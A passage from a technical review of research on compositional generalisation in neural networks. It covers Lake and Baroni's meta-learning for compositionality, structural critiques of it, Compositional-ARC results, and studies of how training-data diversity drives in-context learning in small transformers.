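Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, had tried the main idea on SCAN using a recurrent network with an external memory for the study examples. Each training episode randomly reassigned the words "jump", "run", "walk" and "look" to the four actions, so the network had to look up what "jump" meant each time. Given just the four true meanings as study examples, it then got 99.95% of the add-jump test right, against 0.03% for the same network with ordinary training and no memory.

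This test was lenient in one respect, because the training episodes used all of SCAN's commands and left out only the true assignment of meanings. Lake therefore ran a stricter version with twenty extra verbs and actions, in which "jump" never meant JUMP during training. Accuracy was still 98.71%. But on the length split, it was only 16.64%.

Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, used "meta-learning" for a rather different method. Their training program takes a trial step that improves the network on one batch of examples, checks the adjusted weights on a second batch of similar examples, and then makes an update that helps with both. This is meant to discourage the network from memorising whole phrases. The network's input contains no study examples, so it learns only through changes to its weights. The method raised a transformer's accuracy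 on COGS from 58.6% to 66.7%, but choosing the second batch at random gave 64.4%. On SCAN splits with high compound divergence, the transformer's accuracy stayed below 7%.

### Training the transformer

Lake and Baroni's MLC follows the 2019 approach but needs no separate memory. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, distinguish MLC from the better-known kind of meta-learning, which adjusts the weights to each new task by further training. MLC puts a whole task into one input string, with the query first, then all the study examples and their outputs, separated by special symbols. The transformer uses attention to retrieve information from the examples, and its weights stay frozen at test time.

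The network is tiny by current standards, with about 1.4 million parameters. Its encoder and decoder each have three layers of eight attention heads. Training used 100,000 episodes, each with its own random interpretation grammar. A program generated every grammar in the same way:

1. It assigned four words to four different colours.
2. It made three more words into functions, each with either one argument, placed before it, or two, placed on either side.
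3. It decided whether each argument could be any phrase or only a single colour word.
4. It wrote a random recipe for the output, repeating and mixing the arguments up to eight times. One function, for example, turns u and x into x u x u u.

Another rule, the same in every episode, joined the outputs of neighbouring phrases from left to right. The network received up to 14 study examples and 10 queries from each grammar, but never the grammar itself. Lake and Baroni kept the grammar from the human experiment out of training, including every version of it with different words and colours.

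They also trained the network to answer each study example as if it were a query. This auxiliary copy task is trivial for a person because the answer is already in the input, but it teaches the network to look things up there. In Lake's 2019 experiment with four verbs, removing the equivalent task cut accuracy from 99.95% to 5.43%. With the larger set of verbs, removing it made no real difference, probably because the network could then do well only by looking up the meanings.

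Finally, Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human-like mistakes. For 80% of the queries, the target was the correct answer. For the rest, a program produced a wrong answer. With equal probability, it either translated the words one by one or swapped the arguments of each two-argument function half the time. They chose the 80–20 split to match their participants' 80.7% accuracy.

### Comparing the answers

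When the meta-trained transformer always wrote the most probable next symbol, the best of ten training runs answered every query in the human task correctly. The ten runs averaged 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and Lake and Baroni note that some runs don't train successfully.

The other way is to sample answers from the network's probabilities, which gives a spread of responses like those from a group of people. With sampling, the best run was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people. On the six-circle queries, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people. The closeness of the overall figures is unsurprising, since the training targets were correct 80% of the time by design.

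The network's mix of errors was not guaranteed to match people's, and it differed to some extent. One-to-one translations made up 56.3% of the network's errors but 24.4% of people's. For errors on "kiki" instructions that kept the original order, the shares were 13.8% and 23.3%. The network did better at predicting which queries people would find hard, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten queries. That is partly because of the artificial mistakes, since swapping arguments can only affect instructions that contain a two-argument function.

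For a more formal comparison, Lake and Baroni calculated the probability each model assigned to the answers people gave. They summed the natural logarithms of these probabilities, so scores are negative and a score closer to zero is better. A gain of eight points makes the full set of answers about 3,000 times as probable. On the query task, they counted any gap smaller than eight points as a tie. For the guesses without examples, the threshold was 57 points. Every model also had a fitted rate of random slips.

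| Model | Queries | Guesses without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Transformer trained only on the copy task | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| Transformer trained on the 14 study examples alone | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| Symbolic model with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| MLC without human-like mistakes | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
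| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained on both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

The two failed transformers show that neither the architecture nor practice at looking things up is enough for systematic generalisation. The one trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples got none of the queries right in any of ten runs, even though the researchers used the test results to choose the best point to stop training.

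MLC describes people's responses to the queries only as well as a symbolic model with the correct grammar and added biases that produce the same kinds of mistake. MLC's task was harder, because the researchers gave the symbolic model the grammar, while the transformer had to work from the examples.

MLC does far better than the symbolic model on the guesses people made without examples. Lake and Baroni trained MLC on the responses of 23 or 24 participants and tested it on the others, while the symbolic model had only the three biases. MLC could also learn any other regularities in people's guesses, and evidently there were some. This is a good argument for neural networks as models of human behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about systematicity, because the task has no correct answers.

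The transformer matched people less well in a further experiment. Twenty-two people learned, for instance, that "dax" means RED, and then guessed what "zup" means. When the only colours on offer were RED and BLUE, 18 of them chose BLUE. People relaxed this assumption that different words have different meanings, known as mutual exclusivity, when the examples contradicted it or when there were more colours to choose from. Across all such trials they followed it 68.2% of the time, whereas the transformer trained on both tasks followed it 98.0% of the time, whatever the circumstances. The comparison was unfair because the network could use the range of colours only to rule out those not on offer. A network trained on people's responses from this experiment matched them closely, at 68.6%. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC can capture such subtleties but needs training on the kinds of generalisation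 it will have to make.

They also gave the original task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large language model. It averaged 58.0% when the examples and queries ran from the shortest output to the longest, which hints at the length of the answers. With the order shuffled, it averaged 14.0%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are mainly a record of how much the order of examples could matter in 2023.

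### Results on SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni had no random grammars for the two benchmarks, so they made episodes by shuffling the vocabulary of the existing training sets. In SCAN, an episode might pair "walk" with the action JUMP and "left" with the action RUN. Words such as "twice" and "after" kept their meanings, so the network could store those in its weights. At test time, the network received ten study examples with the original meanings and had to answer a query from the test set. In the add-jump test, one of the ten always showed that "jump" means JUMP.

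The table gives the share of wrong answers for MLC and for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add jump | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The improvement on SCAN is striking, but the improvement on COGS is less so, because ordinary training already gave about 94% accuracy on the lexical cases. Kim and Linzen's transformer got only about 41% of these cases right, but Lake and Baroni trained for much longer, which probably explains much of the difference.

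Lake and Baroni also gave MLC some help on COGS. They shuffled meanings within word classes, such as common nouns and proper names, and chose the classes that matter for the hardest lexical cases. They argue that a learner could plausibly discover these classes from how words are distributed in sentences. They also occasionally replaced a common noun with a name in the training episodes, so that the network would get used to seeing one in the other's place.

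MLC got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and the three structural cases in COGS. This is to be expected, because shuffling words during training gives a network practice with new meanings but not with longer outputs or new sentence structures.

Lake and Baroni contrast these failures with the 77.8% on six-circle queries, and suggest that the right training episodes could teach productivity too. But the six-circle answers were longer only than the study examples in the same episode. The training episodes had included answers of up to eight circles, so the network had plenty of practice with answers of that length. In SCAN's length split, however, every test answer is longer than any in training.

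### The condition for success

Lake and Baroni state that their method works when the query is out-of-distribution relative to the study examples but the episode as a whole resembles the training episodes. They say it does not enable a standard network to handle out-of-distribution episodes. Their network also can't produce an output symbol that was absent from its training vocabulary.

Lake and Baroni found 26 function rules that none of the 100,000 training episodes had used, even under another name, and built 130 test episodes around them. One such rule turns u₁ and u₂ into u₂ u₂ u₂ u₁ u₂ u₂ u₁ u₂. MLC applied the new rules correctly over 99% of the time, so it had not just memorised a list of functions. But the new rules were still similar to the training rules, since they came from the same generator and had the same form, and the queries only applied them to pairs of colour words, without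 nesting. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that the released network did much worse in later tests beyond its training range, as does *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026).

The paper nevertheless claims to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas object, fairly, that it never explains why the training should guarantee systematic behaviour. The average of 92.9% over ten runs gives some support to the weaker claim that the method reliably produces systematic networks, but the results varied noticeably between runs and cover only familiar kinds of episode.

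The participants had no such practice with 100,000 invented languages. Lake and Baroni agree that their procedure is not a realistic account of childhood, and say they are modelling adults' skills rather than how adults acquired them. They think children might sharpen their ability to combine words through practice, and cite evidence that this ability changes between infancy and preschool age. Their experiment doesn't test whether practice has this effect in children.

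### From words to grids

In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same training to visual puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid problems. Each example shows a 10×10 grid before and after one object is moved, rotated, reflected, extended or recoloured.

The hidden rules of an episode link three features of an object to three of the possible changes. In one episode, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects that share the grid with a particular marker grow to the left. Of the 12 study examples, two show each change alone, and two show each pair of changes on an object with two of the features. The query shows an object with all three features, so the model has to make all three changes at once.

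Five kinds of change can be grouped into ten sets of three. Mondorf and colleagues trained the network on eight of these sets and tested it on the other two. The test episodes are out-of-distribution in the specific sense that the network has never had to combine those three changes, though it has practised each pair of them as part of other sets.

Lake and Baroni trained an encoder-decoder with 5.7 million parameters on 82,908 episodes, again with a copy task. Its exact-match accuracy was 78.26% on the test episodes and averaged 86.73% over four choices of training and test sets. When they trained a network without episodes, on 1,260 examples from one fixed set of rules, it learned the training examples almost perfectly but got none of the new combinations right.

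Mondorf and colleagues gave the same test to three general-purpose language models, writing the grids as arrays of digits. GPT-4o scored 0.99%, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.66%, and o3-mini, which works through intermediate steps before answering, scored 0.53%. To separate difficulty with grids from difficulty with combining rules, they also ran an easier version in which the three study examples showed the same combination of three changes as the query.

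| Model | Three examples of the same change | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| MLC, 5.7 million parameters | 99.92% | 78.26% |

GPT-4o and Gemini evidently had difficulty with the grids themselves. o3-mini's fall from 64% to under 1% is more informative, and in about 31% of its errors it made only one of the three changes. The comparison is uneven, however, because the small network had trained on tens of thousands of episodes of exactly this type, while the language models had only the prompt. The language models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and o3-mini was run at low reasoning effort to save money, so we can't infer from these scores how current models would do.

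Two language models built for ARC puzzles by the team that won the 2024 ARC Prize make a better comparison. They have 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. With frozen weights, both scored under 1% on the new combinations. After test-time training, which briefly trains a model further on the study examples of the test episodes, they scored 73.70% and 78.20%. The larger model then equalled the MLC network, which is about 1,400 times smaller. But test-time training changes the weights, so the ARC models succeeded by in-weights learning, while the MLC network succeeded in context.

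Mondorf and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the copy task, average accuracy fell from 86.73% to 69.05%, and without the examples of single changes it fell to 75.27%. Removing the examples of pairs lowered accuracy the most, to 21.01%, with very large differences between the four data splits. They suggest that going straight from single changes to three at once is harder than building on pairs.

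The missing pairs may also have left the right answer unclear. For example, a horizontal bar of two cells might have to rotate and grow to the left. If it grows first, the result is a vertical bar of three cells, but if it rotates first, the result is a 2×2 block. Examples of single changes don't show which order to use, but an example of both changes together does. Some of the drop may therefore come from missing information, as with the unfair splits that Geiger and colleagues described, and not only from an inability to combine what the network had learned.

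## Structural tests of the meta-trained models

Lake and Baroni released their trained models and 200 validation episodes from the same generator as the training episodes. If each model always gives its most probable answer, it gets 95–96% of the validation queries right. Later researchers have asked whether the models reach this score by applying the rules of each episode or by reusing arrangements familiar from training.

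### Repeated answers to the same query

Woydt and colleagues sampled ten answers from one of the models for each validation query. In the three worst episodes, only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers were correct. Some mistakes are expected, because the deliberate mistakes in this model's training altered about 13% of its targets. When Hannah Willkomm, Tim Woydt and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, 83.8% of the model's sampled answers were correct overall. The worst episode, number 133, is still far below that. It came last or second to last for all five models they tested, including one trained without the deliberate mistakes.

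In episode 133, "gazzer" triples what comes before it and "fep" doubles it. Several study examples show what "gazzer" means, but "fep" appears in only one, where a colour word followed by "gazzer fep" gives six circles. Since "gazzer" produces three circles, "fep" must double them. The model often tripled for "fep" too, as though the two words meant the same thing.

Other errors in the episode involve grouping. If a two-argument function comes before "fep", the doubling could apply to the last colour alone or to the whole phrase, and one study example supports the last colour alone. Some of the model's answers fit the wrong grouping, while others make sense only if the model also confused doubling with tripling. A learner that always chose the wrong grouping would be mistaken but systematic. Woydt and colleagues think erratic errors are much worse, and attribute them partly to the format,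 which makes the model answer immediately, with no chance to check an inferred rule against the study examples and correct it.

### Small changes to the query

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the released model trained without deliberate mistakes. They kept the invented language and study examples from the human experiment and changed only the query. They generated 100 queries and tested each under every pairing of words and colours. The model answered 51 correctly under every pairing, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

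The model often failed on the query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". "Blicket" puts YELLOW between two REDs, "fep" triples YELLOW, and "kiki" swaps the two results, giving YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The model got this right for 46% of the pairings, although it could answer the same query with "zup" in place of "dax". Lake suggested that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the study examples, in case their fixed order was the cause. Shuffling raised accuracy to 64%, so the order explained only some of the errors.

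Accuracy also depended on which colour the held-out word stood for. With the original order, it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. After shuffling, yellow was still the worst, at 41%. Nothing in the language distinguishes yellow from green, so a learner that applied the rules would do equally well with both.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. The model could learn rules that repeat it two to eight times, the range it had trained on, though accuracy fell towards the upper end. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to output it just once, which is the simplest rule. It even failed to reproduce the study examples for these rules. A new model trained without rules of length four could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included shorter and longer rules.

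### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm and colleagues sort the evidence for compositional ability into three levels. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on a fixed test set. Behavioural evidence comes from changing the structure of the queries or rules in a controlled way and checking whether the model still applies what the study examples demonstrate. Grammar-level evidence would require recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal activity and showing that it accounts for the answers. Behavioural tests can show that a model does not apply rules systematically, but passing them cannot prove that it has the rules, because another process might produce the same answers.

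Their study covers the first two levels. They trained their own copy of Lake and Baroni's transformer, which got 95.2% of the validation queries right, and a recurrent network with an external memory, which got 87.8%. They also tested three released models, which showed similar weaknesses. The figures below are for the most probable answers of their own transformer.

The validation episodes contain little that is new. Of the 200 grammars, 178 reuse a set of functions from training, as Woydt and colleagues had found, and only one of the other 22 contains a new function. Most of the queries are also easy, which largely explains the model's high average accuracy. About 69% of training queries have two to four words, 76.5% apply at most one function, and the validation queries follow much the same distribution. The model was correct on over 99% of the validation queries with no function words,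 but on only 74% of those whose outermost function takes a phrase on each side, as "kiki" does.

A larger network would probably not fix the remaining errors, since doubling the width added only 2.1 percentage points. When Willkomm and colleagues gave the model 40 study examples per episode instead of the 14 it had trained with, accuracy on new queries fell to 2%. The model could no longer even copy the answers to the study examples, so the length of the input was probably a large part of the problem.

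### Longer queries

As queries grew from two words to eight, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. All of these lengths occurred in training, and every correct answer was within the trained limit of eight colours. The recurrent network's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples.

Longer queries might come from harder grammars, so Willkomm and colleagues compared queries of different lengths within each of 293 grammars, keeping each grammar's study examples fixed. Among queries that apply a function, accuracy still fell from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight.

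Accuracy also declines on queries that contain no functions. The model was only 64% accurate on queries of eight colour words that included several different colours, compared with 98.8% when all eight words were the same. This network is evidently poor at keeping track of a varied sequence, even when no rule is involved.

Accuracy also depends on how a query's words are divided between phrases. For a function that swaps two phrases, the model answered 74–78% of seven-word queries correctly when one phrase was a single word, but only 36–51% when both were longer.

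The model failed almost completely beyond the lengths it was trained on. Accuracy was 16.3% on nine-word queries, even when the answer had no more than eight colours, and under 1% on ten-word queries. When the correct answer had more than eight colours, the model almost always stopped after the eighth.

### New kinds of rule

Lake and Baroni had shown that their model could apply new function rules, but those rules came from the same generator as the training rules. Willkomm and colleagues compared new rules from that generator with rules that break one of its regularities.

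For the comparison, they took functions with one colour word on each side and paired them with 19 output patterns of seven colours. Training had included these patterns, but only with functions that take longer phrases. Accuracy on the new pairings was 95%, the same to within a point as on pairings that did occur in training. The rules that break a regularity appeared in the study examples just as often:

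| Change to the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Function word comes before its single argument | 45% |
| Function word comes before both arguments | 13% |
| Function word comes after both arguments | 15% |
| Function takes three arguments | 34% |
| Function ignores its second argument and doubles the first | 31% |

For functions with two arguments and a word in an unusual position, the model reproduced only 68–69% of the study examples, so it had trouble even before the new queries. That doesn't explain the last two rows, where it reproduced essentially all of the study examples.

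In many of its mistakes, the model replaces the new rule with a familiar one. In training, every function produced at least two colours. When a function word left a single colour unchanged, the model output that colour twice in 99% of the queries that applied the function by itself. Every colour word in training also stood for exactly one colour. Willkomm and colleagues gave the model longer expressions from which it could work out that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW, then asked for "dax" alone. It always answered with a single colour, even in episodes where it had reproduced every study example.

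They conclude that the model substitutes new words into familiar structures without inferring the rule behind them. This agrees with the coverage principle, which holds that transformers generalise largely by swapping fragments seen in shared contexts. It also resembles the Compositional-ARC result, where accuracy collapsed when pairs of changes were left out of training.

### Two rules in one query

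The most telling test uses only the two most common kinds of two-argument function in the training data. In each episode, a function f swaps the phrases on either side of it, and a function g leaves them in order. The study examples show each function alone, with longer phrases, and together with the other in both orders, "f g" and "g f". The model reproduced all these examples.

A query may contain both functions, so the model has to know which applies first. The hidden grammar settles this with an ordered list of rules, much as a convention tells people to multiply before adding in 2 + 3 × 4. When f is earlier in the list, g binds more tightly. Take this query, with the colour words from before:

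"dax f wif g lug f zup"

1. The function g joins "wif" and "lug", giving GREEN BLUE.
2. The first f swaps RED with that result, giving GREEN BLUE RED.
3. The second f swaps this with YELLOW, giving YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

Willkomm and colleagues also split the query into two parts. The inner query, "dax f wif g lug", covers the first two steps. The outer query, "wif lug dax f zup", gives the correct result of the inner query as colour words, so only the last step remains. The parts and the whole query used the same study examples. They ran this test on 5,000 sets of queries and also ran a mirror-image version, in which g comes earlier in the list and the query has the form g f g.

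| Query | Inner part | Outer part | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| f g f, with f earlier in the list | 100% | 98.8% | 0% |
| g f g, with g earlier in the list | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |

Length can't explain this, because the model answered every f f f query correctly, and those have the same seven words and three applications. An unfamiliar rule form can't explain it either, since both functions are common in training and the model answered both parts. The study examples allowed only one answer. The experimenters listed every grammar the generator could produce that fitted the examples, and all of them gave the same answer. Training on deliberate mistakes isn't the cause, as the released model that trained without them scored 0% and 2.0%.

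In 80.5% of cases, the model wrongly answered an f g f query with the complete reversal (YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED in the example), which is the right answer to f f f. It seems to have treated g as another f, although it handled g correctly in the inner query.

These two forms were the worst cases. On the other queries that mixed f and g in three applications, accuracy ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%, depending on the form and the order of the rules. On new two-function queries, the model was 89.9–100% correct when the study examples included the relevant order, such as "f g". When they included only the other order, accuracy was 84.1–86.7% if f was earlier in the list, but 5.1–12.4% if g was. The network can therefore combine functions in many arrangements, but its success with some arrangements does not carry over to closely related ones, as systematicity would require it to.

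### Failures that Lake and Baroni anticipated

Lake and Baroni's condition is that an episode must resemble the training episodes. The models' failures fall outside it, since they occur on answers longer than eight colours, function words in new positions, and rules that repeat a colour nine times. Willkomm and colleagues accept this, and count such failures as evidence about which episodes the method can handle.

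The condition does not cover the decline between two and eight words, the effect of how the words in a query are divided, or the failure on f g f. The network may well fail because long queries with several functions are rare in its training data, which would make these queries only nominally in-distribution. But a learner whose success depends on how often it practised each arrangement has the kind of gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn said real minds lack.

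Another possible defence is that the failures are errors of performance, the use of an ability on a particular occasion, rather than of competence, the ability itself. People who understand a rule still make slips when they are tired or distracted. But Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that Lake and Baroni at times seem to present the model trained without mistakes as their model of competence, and that model failed Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests. It is also hard to see what would count as a slip, since the network's most probable answer to a given input is always the same.

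### Incentives and practice

If the model fails on arrangements it has seldom practised, an obvious remedy is more varied practice. Irie and Lake (2024) had already made the general case for this approach in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that networks often fail classic tests because ordinary training neither rewards the desired skill nor gives them a chance to practise it. For example, a network that learns one task after another usually forgets the earlier ones. Its training objective counts only the current task, so it does not penalise forgetting.

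Their remedy is to turn the skill into a training episode with demonstrations S, queries X and correct answers Y. The training program adjusts the weights θ over many episodes to increase

$$p_\theta(Y \mid S, X)$$

which is the probability the network gives to the correct answers after reading the demonstrations. To prevent forgetting, an episode can present examples of one task and then another, followed by queries about both. MLC is the same scheme applied to systematic generalisation. Irie and Lake extend it to learning concepts from a few examples and, more loosely, to reasoning in steps.

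They acknowledge that a network trained this way has the usual weakness on out-of-distribution problems. A model that has practised one sort of compositional task will probably not generalise to a very different one. They suggest that larger models and more varied episodes may be needed. Someone usually has to design the episodes, although the text that large language models train on may naturally supply many of them.

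Willkomm and colleagues doubt that more practice would fix the failure they found. The network had already practised both kinds of function, so adding f g f to the training data would make one more arrangement familiar without showing that the network could work out the next new one. They did not train a model on a broader range of episodes, so they could not test whether broader training would remove such failures or just move them elsewhere.

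### Practice in people

Russin and colleagues suggest that human compositionality may be a product of learning to learn, either over evolution or during a person's life. On this view, people, like MLC, can combine new parts only in kinds of task that experience has prepared them for, so MLC's failure on unfamiliar episodes would not disqualify it as a model of people.

The hypothesis predicts that compositional ability and the ability to learn from information held in mind should both improve with age, and that people should generalise better with familiar kinds of material. Russin and colleagues cite evidence for all three predictions. They add that in some motor-learning tasks, people reliably fail to generalise beyond what they have practised. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also supports the hypothesis. It reports that networks reproduced people's compositional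 generalisation in one experiment through in-context learning, where ordinary in-weights learning failed.

But maturation could also explain the improvement with age, and Russin and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether any task is truly new to someone with a lifetime of experience. That makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. Irie and Lake know of no successful model trained on episodes that imitate a child's environment and amount of data. The hypothesis also does little to explain the f g f result, because the network had practised the parts extensively.

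A fair comparison needs people's answers to the same queries, but neither Goodale and Mascarenhas nor Willkomm and colleagues tested people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail as the model does, and could easily repeat something four times after seeing other numbers of repetitions. Willkomm and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their results do not refute the claim that MLC makes errors where people do. Lake and Baroni's participants got only 72.5% of the six-circle queries right, so they might well find f g f hard too.

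The closest human evidence concerns simpler tasks. Piantadosi and Aslin (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, found that children aged three and a half to four and a half could combine two new functions at better than chance levels, without training or feedback on the combination. Scoring above chance is a much lower standard than the one the transformer failed to meet. Adults are also sensitive to which examples they see and in what order. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, both affected how well people handled new combinations after learning to match coloured shapes to locations.

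## Small transformers trained on many tasks, and when they learn a new one in context

Researchers can more easily study whether broader training would fix failures like MLC's by using tasks much simpler than an invented language. They train a small transformer from scratch on a set of tasks that they know completely, then show it study examples of a task outside that set. Because the tasks are simple, researchers can often calculate the best possible answer and check how close the network comes to it.

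### Data that produce in-context learning

Most words keep their meanings in ordinary text, unlike in MLC's episodes, so a model trained on it has little need to learn in context. Large language models do so anyway. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for features of the data that might explain why.

The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each input sequence had eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a query drawing for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights. But in some sequences, called bursty, the query's character also appeared three times among the eight drawings, and the network could copy the label from there. A second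 character also appeared three times, so picking the most common label would not work.

After training, one test measured in-context learning with four drawings each of two characters that were not in the training data, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the characters at random. Another test measured in-weights learning by asking the network to label a trained character that was missing from the eight examples.

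A higher share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect. In-context learning also increased when each character had several possible labels, or when the network saw 20 different drawings of a character instead of one. All these changes except the increase in burstiness make the labels harder to memorise.

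Most of the networks learned in one way or the other, but not both. The exception came from skewed data, in which the character of rank x appears with a frequency proportional to

$$\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

The network learned only in context when all characters were equally common (α = 0), and only in its weights when a few characters dominated (large α). At α = 1, where the second most common character appears half as often as the first, it memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones in context. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best α may differ in other training set-ups.

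The training data alone were not enough for in-context learning, since recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never did better than chance on the in-context test.

This is a modest kind of in-context learning, because a network can pass the test by finding a similar drawing and copying the label that follows it, without combining anything.

### Rules from the weights, similarity from the context

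*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), a companion study from the same year, did involve a new combination. Its items have two features, the first either A or B and the second either X or W. The network learns that AX and AW have one label and BW has another, then has to label BX.

In rule-based generalisation, the learner finds the simplest rule, which is that the first feature is enough to predict the label, and gives BX the same label as BW. In exemplar-based generalisation, the learner compares BX with each item it knows. BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so the learner is equally likely to choose either label. The three examples don't prove that the rule is right, so the test measures a network's bias rather than its accuracy.

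When the network had learned the three labels in its weights, it always followed the rule. When the three labelled items appeared only in its input, it chose the two labels equally often. Adding layers, attention heads or classes of item did not make it more rule-based in context, but training it on sequences that required the rule did. It then applied such rules to new sequences. This fits Lake and Baroni's finding that training a network to look things up in its input is not enough for systematic generalisation.

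### The task-diversity threshold

Task diversity is the number of different tasks seen in training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measures its effect using linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example pairs a random list of eight numbers, x, with an answer, y, which is the dot product of w and x plus some noise. The network sees up to 16 of these pairs and predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it.

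Before training, the researchers drew a fixed number of tasks from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. They then compared the network with two ideal predictors. One knows the training tasks and nothing else. It weights each task by how well it fits the study examples and averages them. The other, ridge regression, is the best predictor for tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution. Their estimates of w are:

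$$\hat{w}_{\text{memorising}}=\frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}\qquad\qquad \hat{w}_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{T}y$$

Here E_i is the total squared error of training task w_i on the study examples, and σ² is the noise variance. The rows of X are the inputs of the study examples, y lists their answers, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose w is a single number instead of eight, the two training tasks have w = 1 and w = −1, and the new task has w = 2. The study examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and σ² is 0.25. The squared errors are 5 for the first training task and 45 for the second, so the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on the first and estimates w as 1. Ridge regression estimates w as (1×2 + 2×4) / (1 + 4 + 0.25), or about 1.9. For x = 3, the memorising predictor gives 3 and ridge regression gives 5.7, while the correct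 answer is 6.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did far better on new tasks than the memorising predictor could.

The researchers then trained the network on more sequences without adding tasks. Since the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training error, extra training should bring the network closer to it. It did so only up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression. More sequences therefore helped the network learn new tasks only if the training data included enough different tasks, and otherwise made it worse at them.

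The network's limited capacity to store tasks exactly is at least part of the explanation, since a smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. But the transformer still did better on new tasks than a memorising predictor that deliberately blurred its stored tasks, even when the blurring was tuned to do as well as possible on new tasks. Covering the space of tasks does not explain the result either, because doubling the length of w from 8 to 16 and then to 32 only roughly doubled the threshold each time, while the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially.

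*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) notes that adding tasks changes how often the network sees each one and how well it learns them. In its experiments, transfer to a new task depended on which tasks the network had learned together.

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so they were unseen but typical, much like the new grammars in Lake and Baroni's validation episodes.

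### Modular arithmetic

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used tasks of the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

where "mod 29" means the remainder after dividing by 29. The hidden pair (a, b) defines the task, which makes 841 possible tasks. The network sees up to 32 examples of x, y and z and has to predict each z, without ever seeing a or b.

The researchers held out some of the tasks and some of the (x, y) inputs to test the two kinds of novelty separately. With few training tasks and few inputs, a six-layer transformer only memorised. With more inputs, it could answer new inputs for familiar tasks. Once it had trained on about 256 tasks, it could also solve tasks with new values of (a, b), while its accuracy on the training tasks fell. He and colleagues interpret this as a change of method, from identifying a remembered task to working out the answer from the examples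 when there are too many tasks to remember.

He and colleagues found two such methods. Suppose the hidden task is z = 2x + 5y modulo 29, and one example is x = 1, y = 3, z = 17. If the query is x = 2, y = 6, both inputs have doubled, so z must double too, giving 34, which is 5 modulo 29. They call this ratio matching, and it works only if the query is a multiple of some example. The more general method, modular regression, adds multiples of several examples. If another example is x = 4, y = 1, z = 13, the query x = 5, y = 4 is the sum of the two examples, so its answer is 17 + 13 = 30, which is 1 modulo 29.

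A two-layer transformer was the smallest that could solve any new tasks, but it mostly relied on ratio matching even with many examples. A four-layer transformer switched from ratio matching to modular regression as the number of examples grew, and became nearly perfect. This experiment comes closest in this section to compositional reasoning, because the network combines several study examples that are each insufficient to give the answer.

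With 256 training tasks, the six-layer network learned to solve new tasks in context, then lost the ability as training went on. The four-layer network kept it, and the two-layer network never acquired it with so few tasks. He et al. suggest that the deepest network had enough capacity for memorisation to eventually replace this ability.

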